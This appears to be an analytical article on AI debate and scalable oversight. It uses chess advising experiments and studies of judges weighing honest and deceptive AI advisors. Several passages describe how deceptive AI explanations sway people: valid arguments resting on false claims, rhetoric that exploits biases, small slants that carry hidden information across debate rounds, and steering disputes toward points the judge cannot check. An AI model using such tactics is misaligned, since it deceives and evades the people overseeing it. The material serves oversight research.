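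Warning judges about liars may just make them less likely to follow any advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received AI advice that was right 75% of the time, presented in several ways. The presentation changed how often they followed the advice but hardly changed how well they told good advice from bad. Among the language-model agents that voted on chess moves, a false warning about an imposter did considerable damage by itself.

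An organiser can separate these effects by combining the all-honest games suggested in 2023 with Land's rounds without a deceiver. Judges of equal strength would play in four conditions: without advice, with advisors they know to be honest, with honest advisors after a warning that some may be lying, and with liars after the same warning. The organiser would draw lots to decide whether liars are present, so that the warning is true.

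| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No advice against honest advisors, without a warning | Benefit of good advice |
| Honest advisors without a warning against honest advisors with one | Cost of suspicion |
| Honest advisors with a warning against liars with the same warning | Damage done by lies |

The honest advisors should be equally strong, since even the International Master was wrong on a quarter of the positions. The judge's own choice should also be recorded before any advice is given, as the Lebanese experiment did and Miller and colleagues had proposed. The organiser can then look only at cases where judge and advisor disagreed, and count separately how often the judge accepted good and bad recommendations. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this method, and where no first choice was recorded, it estimates acceptance from a group that received no advice. Alex won the first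 full game by weighing the moves he was offered, but there is no record of his first choices and no group that played without advice.

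## Experiments on explanations: when reasons help the judge and when they mislead

The players in Lebanon saw only an advisor's answers, while the judges in the 2023 trials also heard reasons. Nobody repeated those trials with recommendations alone, so we can't tell from them whether the reasons helped. The usual argument for giving reasons is that they let people check an answer. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) argues that people who can't see how a system reached a prediction can't test it against their own knowledge, and so can't correct its mistakes. But a deceptive advisor also gives reasons, and picks ones that will hold up to whatever checking the judge is likely to do.

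### Endgames with and without reasons

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, compared reasons with bare recommendations in chess. They recruited 68 people who knew the rules through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They removed eight who missed a day or won every game, which left 60, or about 15 for each of four kinds of practice:

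- **No help.** The player practised alone.
- **Highlighted move.** The board showed the engine's best move in colour.
- **Engine reasons.** The player also read a sentence based on factors in Stockfish's evaluation, such as the safety of the king, the number of available moves or a pawn's chance of promotion.
- **Concrete reasons.** The player got all of this and could also read that a move captured a piece, gave check or led to checkmate.

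All the advice was honest. On each of three consecutive days, the players played nine endgames as White against Stockfish at full strength. White could win each position in fewer than five moves, and the players were allowed ten. Help appeared only in the middle three games of each day. The researchers measured performance in the other six, when everyone played alone, so the experiment tested what the players had learned rather than how well they used advice as they received it.

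Players who had practised with concrete reasons won more of these unaided games than those who had practised alone or with highlighted moves. Players who had practised with engine reasons did not do significantly better than either of those two groups. The difference between concrete and engine reasons was also not significant, and the groups were small, so these results do not establish that concrete reasons are better than engine reasons.

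A second measure, average move quality, ranks each chosen move among all the legal ones. On this measure, concrete reasons do better than practising alone but no better than highlighted moves. With 21 legal moves, the second-best scores 95 out of 100 even if the best gives checkmate and the second-best throws away the win. Wins are therefore a more useful measure of how players handle critical moves.

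The advantage of concrete reasons, if it is real, may arise because a beginner can see on the board whether a move gives check, but needs experience to know how much a safer king is worth. Concrete reasons may also have taught players to look for checkmate, which would help them win without making them any better at assessing advice. The experiment contained no bad advice, so it cannot separate these explanations.

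Reasons also affected how players saw their own progress. On all three days, those given concrete reasons were more inclined to think they had improved than those who had practised alone or with highlighted moves. Das and Chernova's published significance tests show that players given engine reasons were also more inclined to think so than those who had practised alone on the first two days, although the paper's text reports no significant difference. If the tests are right, engine reasons made players feel they were improving when their results were no better.

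### Better judgement or just more agreement?

Across many tasks, explanations add little to the advice itself. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on people who classified things with the help of AI. People who got advice with explanations did better than people without any help, but only slightly better than people who got the advice alone. The comparison with advice alone covered 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed the features behind a prediction, showed similar cases or described what would have changed the answer.

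Even these small gains do not prove that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. Suppose a judge and an advisor disagree about a choice between two options, so that exactly one of them is right. If explanations make the judge accept more advice of every kind, the change in correct decisions is

gain = a(2p − 1),

where a is the increase in acceptance and p is the share of disagreements in which the advisor is right. With a = 10 percentage points and p = 0.75, the judge gains five points without having become any better at assessing advice. At p = 0.5 the gain is zero, and at p = 0.4 the judge loses two points. An explanation that merely persuades will therefore look helpful in any study where the advisor is usually right. The endgame experiment avoids this problem because the players had no advice to accept in the games that counted.

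The benefit of explanations may also depend on what the judge already knows. In an online experiment, Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022), *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, found that people with more expertise trusted an AI advisor less. They concluded that explanations may be overrated for people with little expertise but are vital for experts. This makes sense if experts have more knowledge to test a reason against. Still, the players in the endgame experiment were not experts, and they seem to have benefited from reasons they could check on the board.

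### Reasons for wrong answers

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested what happens when an AI system argues for a wrong answer. They asked 589 people in the United States to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their rating. About half saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", and the rest also saw a reason. All participants received both correct and wrong labels, and learned only at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive.

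The reasons came from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that newer models had surpassed by the time the paper appeared. The researchers had it complete the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for each headline, then selected the better results. One false headline claimed that Putin had bombed a villa Biden owned in Ukraine. The deceptive explanation cited a newspaper report that bombs had hit a highway near a village where Biden had a villa. The honest explanation was that the claim was unproven and that Biden had never owned property in Ukraine. A reader who has only these explanations cannot tell which is invented.

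Adding up the coefficients of the paper's statistical model gives these average ratings:

| What people saw | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label with a reason | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label with a reason | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Most of the shift in belief came from the wrong label alone. Compared with a correct label, it raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. A deceptive reason added another 0.25 points in each direction, enough that people believed false headlines slightly more than true ones. Honest reasons helped less, by 0.07 points for false headlines and 0.15 for true ones. The paper also reports −1.72 for wrong labels and −0.72 for deceptive reasons on true headlines. These figures are larger because they are interaction terms, which compare the effect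 on true headlines with the effect on false ones.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, changing people's ratings by 0.40 points more for true headlines and 0.29 more for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and it is not quite fair to the honest explanations. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation but can go down by three after a deceptive one. If people's first ratings are usually on the correct side of the scale, deceptive explanations will change them more even when they are no better argued than honest ones. The comparison between labels with and without reasons is stronger evidence, because both kinds of label push ratings in the same direction.

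Another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements. A wrong label without an explanation had a larger effect here, raising belief in false statements by 1.19 points and lowering belief in true ones by 1.38. Adding deceptive reasons had no significant further effect. Perhaps people knew so little about the answers that a label was enough to sway them. A beginner choosing between two quiet chess moves may be similarly unsure and follow whichever advisor speaks first, whatever reasons the advisor gives.

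Scoring higher on a test of reflective thinking did not significantly protect people from deceptive reasons. People who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more when they read a deceptive reason, by 0.18 points for each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge. But they rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a fluent explanation may have made them feel well informed.

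These results come from people who heard one advisor and had no warning that it might lie. Judges in Deception Chess expect lies and hear objections from rival advisors, so they should be harder to mislead than the headline readers.

### Checking the logic without knowing the facts

Deceptive reasons were less effective when they did not support the label. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label is correct. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), lists the statements and explanations, and its trivia examples show that validity is separate from truth. One true statement was that the Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators. The deceptive explanation was that it has only 44, which is false but valid, since a building with 44 elevators does not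 have more than 70. The honest explanation was that it has more elevators than the Chrysler Building, which does not establish that it has more than 70.

For false headlines, belief was 0.92 points higher after a valid deceptive explanation than after a valid honest one. When the explanations were invalid, the difference fell to 0.57 points. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. In the earlier version, the researchers also had a newer model, GPT-4, estimate how the public would see each claim in the deceptive explanations. People tended to believe false headlines more when the claims seemed to support the label, but how true the claims seemed had no significant effect.

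The evidence on validity has two weaknesses. The paper describes the main analysis as limited to people who saw explanations, but the published results are based on all 11,780 ratings, which would include those of people who saw only labels. Each headline also had only one deceptive explanation, so some of the difference between valid and invalid reasons may come from the headlines themselves.

If the finding is sound, people can notice that a reason fails to support its conclusion without knowing anything about the subject, but they need to know the building to reject the claim about 44 elevators. A deceptive chess advisor should therefore do best with a valid argument from a false claim about the position. For example, "Your knight will dominate the game from c5, because White can never drive it away" is a good argument if the second half is true, and a beginner may be unable to tell whether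 it is.

### A three-move line and a twelve-move line

An explanation helps when it breaks a recommendation into steps the judge can check. Suppose White has rooks on d1 and d2, and the d-file is otherwise empty. Black's king is on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and Black's only other piece is a rook on c8. An advisor recommends moving the d2 rook to d8 and gives the line Rd8+ Rxd8, Rxd8 checkmate, which is three moves long, counting both sides' moves.

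A beginner can check this line by asking whether Black has any answer to the first check except capturing the rook, and whether Black has any answer to the second. Black has neither, so the recommendation is good whoever made it. If Black also had a bishop on f6, the line would fail because the bishop could capture on d8. The beginner could discover this by asking what else attacks that square.

Suppose the advisor recommends a quiet move for White and supports it with a line of twelve moves, six by each side. If Black has three sensible replies each time, there are 3⁶ = 729 ways for Black to play, and the advisor has shown one. The judge can confirm that every move is legal and that White looks comfortable at the end. But Black may have had a much better first reply, and a deceptive advisor needs only one weak reply somewhere in the line to make a bad recommendation look good. The final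 position may also be as hard to judge as the one on the board.

The length of a line is only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify. A judge with a board can verify a long series of checks if each leaves Black a single legal reply, but may be unable to assess a line of three quiet moves. The form of an explanation matters less than whether the particular judge can find the mistake if there is one. That might be why Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation, since any of those types may be easy or hard to verify.

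The same idea gives a rule for how much an explanation should change a judge's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of honest explanations pass the judge's checks but only 30% of deceptive ones do. An explanation that passes then triples the odds that the advisor is honest, so a judge who was 50% sure of the advisor's honesty should become 75% sure. If the checks are so weak that 90% of both kinds pass, the judge should stay at 50%. Any confidence gained from the explanation would then be unjustified, like that of Willis's respondent, who became 75% sure of the liar after a series of answers about the wrong reply.

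### Does detail favour the honest advisor?

One reader of Zane's account thought invented details were hard to keep consistent. That view came from playing social deduction games, in which some players secretly work against the rest, and every detail a liar adds gives the others another chance to catch a contradiction.

The headline experiment provides a little evidence on the effect of detail. For the earlier version of the paper, the researchers used GPT-4 to split each deceptive explanation into separate claims. Each additional claim was associated with 0.13 points less belief in false headlines, so deception with more claims was less successful. For true headlines, the number of claims made almost no difference. For true trivia statements, deception with more claims was more successful, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points less belief in the truth. The researchers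 did not deliberately vary the number of claims, so explanations with more claims may have differed in other ways. These results do not show that detail favours either honest or deceptive advisors.

The argument may not carry over well to chess. A liar in a social deduction game has to make up events, but a chess advisor can draw on many real lines. Every move in a misleading line can be legal, and the advisor may only have to choose a poor reply for the opponent, without saying anything false about the board. Invention is also easy for a language model. Danry and colleagues point out that such systems can produce deceptive explanations at a fraction of what it would cost people to write them.

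Contradictions also hurt a liar only if someone notices them, and Willis's respondent never compared the deceptive advisor's answers about h3 and h4.

Detail can also make an honest advisor look deceptive. To use invented numbers again, if each move in an honest advisor's line has a 97% chance of being sound, a three-move line is free of mistakes about 91% of the time and a twelve-move line only about 69%. A judge who takes every mistake as a sign of deceit would reject almost a third of the honest twelve-move lines. Even a flawless line can arouse suspicion if it skips something a strong player considers obvious, as happened to the honest advisor in Willis's first position.

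The reader's argument is more convincing when the details constrain one another and the judge knows which ones to check. A judge could ask an advisor to name the opponent's best reply to each candidate move before asking for any lines, and then compare the answers. An advisor who calls a reply harmless in one line will find it awkward to call the same reply strong in a similar one. This doesn't take much chess skill, but it takes time and good notes.

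A rival advisor as strong as the liar may see at once that Black has a better second move, and can point to that move alone. The judge then has to examine one reply instead of 729 continuations, although deciding whether that reply is better may still take more skill than the judge has.

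## Larger debate experiments with weak judges outside chess

Outside chess, researchers have compared debate with consultancy over hundreds of sessions. The chess evidence, two games and a few forum replies, is too limited to show whether a judge decides better when a rival advisor can point out mistakes.

### Stories the judge could not read

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University as debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates on the university's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story and argued about a question with one right and one wrong answer. The judge had not read the story. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the software verified the quotations. The judge decided when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round.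 In consultancy, the single advisor got twice the space.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates also took fewer rounds, 2.7 on average against 4 for consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, so if honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, judges were right about 88% of the time with an honest one. Adding an opposing debater therefore lowered accuracy slightly when the consultant would have been honest and raised it a great deal when the consultant would have lied. Whether debate improves accuracy overall depends on how common dishonest consultants are. If 84% of consultants were honest, a judge who believed all of them would be right as often as the judges of debates.

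The researchers also ran sessions with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, in place of the human advisors.

| Advisors | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Skilled people | 84% | 74% |

More skilled debaters seemed to make judges more accurate, while more skilled consultants made them less accurate. GPT-4 was a poor liar, and judges did better when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). If these effects of skill hold, debate should become more valuable as advisors improve. But neither effect was statistically significant, two levels of skill are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did.

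In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater contributed to the error by failing to use important evidence, much as Zane missed the refutation of d6 in the first chess game. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In the consultancies that judges got wrong, the most common problem (52%) was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

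### When the judge can see everything

Nothing on a chessboard is hidden, so experiments that give the judge the whole problem are closer to the chess trials. Kenton and colleagues compared tasks that hide information from the judge with tasks that don't, using language models as both advisors and judges. They took 128 questions from each of nine question sets. Three sets came with an article that only the advisors could read. The other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, hid nothing from the judge.

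Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but it did less well when compared with a judge who answered alone. When the judge couldn't see an article that the debaters could, debate helped, though less than letting the judge read the article. When nothing was hidden, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing. Much of debate's success with hidden texts may therefore come from supplying missing information, which a chess judge doesn't need. Kenton and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that developers train language models to answer questions but seldom to judge debates. Their judges were also early models, such as GPT-3.5, and newer ones might get more from the arguments.

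In another setup, an advisor chose which answer to defend. A lone advisor convinced the judge equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When the advisor faced an opponent, the judge accepted its right answers slightly less often and its wrong answers much less often.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One language model solved a programming problem or a puzzle with coloured grids. A critic, another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model then judged the solution. Three of five pairings of advisor and judge did significantly better with a critic than without one, and the other two gained nothing. Under the main instructions, the gains were about 14 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong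 solutions, and they came mostly from better recognition of wrong solutions.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge checked less after hearing the critic, summarising the objection as if it were testimony. The chess advisors were much more skilled than their judges. A lack of checking may explain more of what happened to Max, who heard Conor's correct warning at move 22 and took the rook immediately.

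Five pairings are too few to prove the rule, and each advisor argued for what it believed, so none had to lie. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so in chess trials a single objection from an independent advisor may give a judge most of the benefit of a long debate.

### People judging AI debaters

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. The judges could question the advisors, which were copies of the language model GPT-4o with sources to cite.

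*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Its five experiments included 507 people. About half of them began with a false belief about the general subject. Both studies recorded the judge's answer before and after the advice.

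| Subject | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Consultancy hardly changed judges' overall accuracy on COVID-19, but it changed many individual answers. Among judges who started with the right answer and met a consultant arguing for the wrong one, only 49.3% were still right afterwards. Consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the truth. Among judges who started wrong and met such a consultant, 74.7% ended up right.

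The 16-point rise in the newer study partly reflects the judges' low starting accuracy. They chose between two statements, so tossing a coin would have raised their accuracy from 41% to about 50%. The consultancy group started at 51% and could not have improved this way. The final accuracy of 57.6% is therefore modest, although the improvement was statistically significant.

Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several people who had read the same debate. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and giving more weight to confident judges raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy. No chess trial has used a panel of judges, but it would be easy to collect independent votes on a move.

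Having an opponent in the debate does not protect a judge from every kind of persuasion. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used rhetorical techniques meant to exploit common biases. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study used only versions that had already swayed at least one language model, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. An honest chess advisor could use the same techniques, but since they work whether or not the advisor is right, they would help the judge only by accident.

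### Measuring whether honesty pays

All these comparisons count correct verdicts. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that a judge who believes everything an AI system says will score well as long as the system happens to be honest, although nobody is overseeing it. They propose measuring how much better an advisor does by defending the truth:

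agent score difference = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the advisor's answer when that answer is true, and p_false is the probability when it is false. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives 1 in both cases, so the difference is 0 and the advisor does as well by lying as by being honest.

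A rough calculation with the science-fiction stories, using the share of judges an advisor convinced as the probability, shows how the measure changes the comparison. Honest consultants convinced about 88% of judges and dishonest ones 40%, which gives ln(0.88/0.40) ≈ 0.79. In debate, the honest side convinced 84% and the dishonest side 16%, which gives ln(0.84/0.16) ≈ 1.66. Debate was only ten percentage points more accurate, but on this measure it gave an advisor about twice as much reason to be honest.

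Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small trial with 100 school mathematics problems and one judge model. The judge scored highest with debate, and scored lower with consultancy than with no advice. More persuasive debaters also increased the advantage of honesty in debate but not in consultancy, which fits the pattern in the story experiment.

The new measure still depends only on the verdict, so it misses influence that leaves the verdict correct, which is the kind Holland and colleagues warn about. In their mathematical model, an advisor can slant each statement by a small enough amount that its chance of winning doesn't change, but the information the slants convey about an unrelated question can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest that the opposing debater should look for the same slant over several rounds, because no single statement would reveal it.

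The argument is theoretical and involves no human judges. In chess, an advisor might always recommend the best move but choose examples that teach the judge to undervalue bishops. The judge would win the game but play worse in the next one. Neither accuracy nor the agent score difference would show this.

### How the judge's ability changes the odds

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the Elo formula from chess to predict how often oversight succeeds. Each language model gets one rating as a debate judge and another as a debater. The judge's rating minus the debaters' rating predicts the probability of a correct verdict, just as the difference between two chess ratings predicts a player's expected score.

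The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They expected a model's rating to stay flat below some minimum ability, where it cannot do the task, then rise in a straight line as general ability increases, and level off once the model has mastered the task.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every debater is rated 1000. A judge's debate rating is also 1000 if the judge's general ability is 1000 or less. Above that, the rating rises by half a point for each extra point of ability, up to a maximum of 1300.

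| Judge's general ability | Judge's debate rating | Probability of a right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1000 | 0.50 |
| 1200 | 1100 | 0.64 |
| 1400 | 1200 | 0.76 |
| 1800 | 1300 | 0.85 |

The debaters' rating stays the same in the example because Engels and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Judges improved with general ability, but stronger debaters did not fool them more often, presumably because a better liar also faces a better honest opponent. Success in debate therefore depends more on the judge's ability than on the gap between judge and debaters. The second chess game had a weaker judge and somewhat stronger advisors, so it changed both the judge's ability and the gap. An organiser could separate their effects by keeping the same judges and replacing only the advisors.

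The evidence for this is thin. Engels and colleagues used 20 questions from each of four sets, and on one set the judges hardly improved with ability either. They also estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time on a system 400 points above the first trusted judge in general ability, with intermediate models supervising one another in a chain. A judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The 400 points are based on comparisons of chatbots and cannot be compared with a 400-point gap in chess.

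### Is chess a harder case?

In the story experiment, the judge could not see the story but could understand any part of it. Once the honest debater had found the right sentence, the judge only had to read it. Quotations were certified, so neither side could invent evidence. A quotation taken out of context can mislead, but the opponent can quote the next sentence. The debaters settled most questions by revealing about 3.5% of the story.

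A chess judge has all the evidence from the start but may not know what it means. The judge can see from the board that a move is legal, which is as certain as a certified quotation but much less useful. An engine's evaluation of the position at the end of a line would be a better equivalent, but Zane did not allow engines. If an organiser allowed one certified evaluation per dispute, they would have to exclude the positions immediately after the recommended moves, since those evaluations would reveal the answer.

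Chess arguments are also harder to follow, because a judge without a board has to remember where every piece stands after each move, while a reader can go back to a sentence. For these reasons chess is probably a harder case for debate than reading comprehension, especially in quiet positions. It is easier in one respect than the questions about science and technology, because a chess judge can try out a reply on the board, while the judges of those questions had no way to test a disputed fact. The programming and grid problems are the most similar to chess, and debate helped on them only when the judge did the checking.

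### Narrowing a dispute to one move

The reader who lost faith in AI debate after the second chess game thought that a weak judge may be able to follow only general principles, and that these cannot settle a concrete position.

According to debate theory, the advisors can avoid having to settle the principles by finding a concrete claim on which they disagree, then narrowing the dispute to smaller parts of that claim until the judge can check what remains. In one protocol that Holland and colleagues describe, one advisor reports a long computation step by step, and the other may interrupt at any step and call it wrong. The judge then checks only that step.

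In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of a debate an ideal judge has to read. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits, less than four letters of text.

In chess, the advisor who recommends a move would choose the judge's later moves, and the advisor who calls it a mistake would choose the opponent's replies. If each side has three sensible moves at every turn, there are 3¹² = 531,441 ways to play the next six moves by each side, but the advisors make only twelve choices and follow one line. A deceptive advisor could no longer make a bad move look good by picking a weak reply for the opponent, because the rival advisor would pick that reply.

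This works only if the line ends in a position the judge can evaluate. At move 22 of the second game, the line would have ended at once, with White taking Max's queen. In Willis's open debate, the respondent followed the engine for six moves by each side after ...fxg4 and still could not see why Black was winning. Narrowing that dispute would have left another position to evaluate. The advisors could have continued, but they would eventually have played the game to its end, which Zane had ruled out. The honest advisor also has to choose every reply well, since one weak reply can make a true claim look false.

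*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a cooperative way to narrow disputes, using language models and expert-level questions. Two advisors who disagreed looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when the advisors had to keep defending their first answers.

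The result does not show that narrowing made the remaining disputes easier to judge. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the advisors agree on the right answer in 45% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 20%, and still disagree in 35%. A judge who accepts every agreement and guesses at random on the rest will be right 62.5% of the time. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisors reason honestly, and acknowledge that their method would be as vulnerable as debate if an advisor were dishonest. A deceptive chess advisor would benefit from refusing to concede and steering the dispute towards a point the judge cannot check.

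The objection about general principles therefore holds only for some positions, depending on how far the disputed move is from a result the judge can recognise, such as the loss of a queen. An organiser could test positions at different distances to find out how far away the result can be before a rival advisor stops helping.

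## How much the chess results can show: sample size and design

The chess trials have produced far too few decisions to show how far ahead a result can lie before a rival advisor stops helping. The 2023 trials produced two full games and seven choices between recommended moves. Five people made the seven choices, because two of those who judged Willis's fixed debate also took a side in his open one. They picked the worse move four times.

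### What seven choices can rule out

Suppose that every choice has the same probability p of being wrong and that no choice affects another. The probability of exactly k wrong choices out of seven is then

C(7, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(7−k),

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k choices out of seven. A 95% interval drops the values of p that would make the actual result too surprising. If p were 0.18, four or more wrong choices would turn up only about 2.5% of the time. If p were 0.90, four or fewer would turn up only about 2.5% of the time. The true error rate could therefore lie anywhere from about 18% to 90%. That range covers a judge who is right four times in five, one who tosses a coin, and one whom liars fool almost every time.

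Even this interval is too narrow, because the seven choices came from only five people and two positions. If one position was unusually misleading, several of the errors would have the same cause. The sample is also so small that random guessing would produce at least six correct choices out of seven about 6% of the time, so only a perfect score would have been significant evidence that the judges did better than chance.

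One win in two full games gives an interval of about 1% to 99% for the winning rate. Alex's win is a little more informative than that interval suggests, because the rating formula predicts a score of only 0.09 for him without advice. But that prediction relies on Zane's guesses about both players' ratings. If the real gap was 150 points instead of 400, Alex's expected score without advice would have been about 0.30, and a win would not have been surprising.

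### How many choices would be enough

Suppose a judge hears two advisors and is really right 60% of the time, while a guesser is right 50% of the time. An organiser usually wants a test that mistakes a guesser for something else only 5% of the time, and that detects the better judge 80% of the time. The standard multipliers for those two requirements are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of choices needed is

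n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]²

n = [(0.98 + 0.41) / 0.1]² ≈ 194.

The number falls quickly as the judge gets better.

| Judge's true accuracy | Independent choices needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Comparing two conditions requires more choices, because the organiser has to estimate both accuracies. If reasons raised accuracy from 60% to 70%, detecting the increase would take about 356 choices with reasons and 356 without.

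The total of 194 choices is enough only if the choices are independent, and 20 choices by one person provide less information than one choice each by 20 people. If each judge makes m choices and ρ is the correlation between choices by the same judge, the organiser has to multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 choices each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so 194 choices become about 380. That requires only 19 judges, who are much easier to find than 194.

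### From one move to a whole game

A judge who is right on most single moves can still lose most games. If a judge is right at 80% of critical moves, a game has five of them, and any mistake loses, the judge has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of avoiding a loss.

| Accuracy at each critical move | Survives 3 | Survives 5 | Survives 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 8% | under 1% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
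| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

The judge would have to be right at almost 96% of critical moves to get through five without a mistake 80% of the time. This calculation illustrates Zane's worry in *Deception Chess* that "it could only take one mistake to lose the game".

The table assumes that the judge is equally likely to be right at every critical move, whatever happened at the earlier ones. A judge who learns who is lying will survive more often than the table shows. If accuracy rises from 80% at the first critical move to 85%, 90%, 95% and 98% at the next four, the judge survives all five about 57% of the time. A patient liar may reduce survival by giving good advice at the early moves, which can leave the judge less careful at the last one. Survival also depends on how much judges differ in accuracy. If half of a group is right 95% of the time and the other half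 65%, the average is still 80%, but about 44% of the group survives five moves.

Not every mistake loses the game. Alex's pawn push to d6 was an error, but he still won because the bot played worse. If opponents punish only half of the mistakes, a judge who is right 80% of the time gets through five critical moves without a punished mistake 59% of the time.

An engine's top move can also fail to help a player, because it may lead to a position that the player then handles badly. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) studied chess players who got a limited number of recommendations. In simulations and in a study with people, recommendations that allowed for the player's likely later mistakes did better than the engine's top moves, particularly for weak and middling players. A score on isolated positions that treats the engine's top move as the right answer could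 therefore overstate how much the same advice would help in a game. The human study assumed that players follow recommendations exactly, so it doesn't show which kind of advice they would accept.

### Telling two honest engines apart

Muireall, a LessWrong user, suggested running a simpler experiment before studying deception. Two chess engines of different strength would each recommend the best moves they can, and a person would try to work out which engine is stronger. The experiment would examine how many recommendations the person needs and whether there is a quicker way to tell than having the engines play each other.

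Muireall began by estimating how many levels of skill chess has. Ratings run from roughly 800 to 3500, and a difference of 300 points is enough to tell two players apart reasonably well, so there are nine or ten levels. The top of the range is now a little higher, as *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish at 3652 on a computer rating list in April 2026. The count is loose because it mixes human and computer ratings. If a game consists of 30 equally important choices, dividing the number of levels by √30 leaves fewer than two levels for a single move. One recommendation might then be enough to tell a beginner from an engine, but hardly enough to tell apart players in between.

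The rating formula gives a rough estimate of how many observations are needed. With a gap of 300 points, the stronger engine scores about 0.85 per game, and about 14 games would identify it, if draws are ignored. On the same assumption of equal choices, the gap on one move shrinks to about 55 points, and the stronger engine's move is better about 58% of the time. An observer who could always tell which of two moves was better would then still need about 320 recommendations to identify the stronger engine. If a few blunders decide most games, as Muireall suspected, about 14 critical moves might be enough, but the observer would have to recognise which moves were critical.

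Some real players are much closer than 300 points. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading language models of February 2026 play 40 games against each rival. On a scale that puts the weakest model at 0, Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 1325 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 1297. A gap of 28 points predicts a score of 0.54 for the stronger model, so the two would need to play each other about 1,200 times to show which is stronger. Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 236, so a handful of games against either would be enough to show that it is weaker. A model also lost if it failed four times to name a legal move, so the ratings partly reflect how reliably it names legal moves as well as how well it plays.

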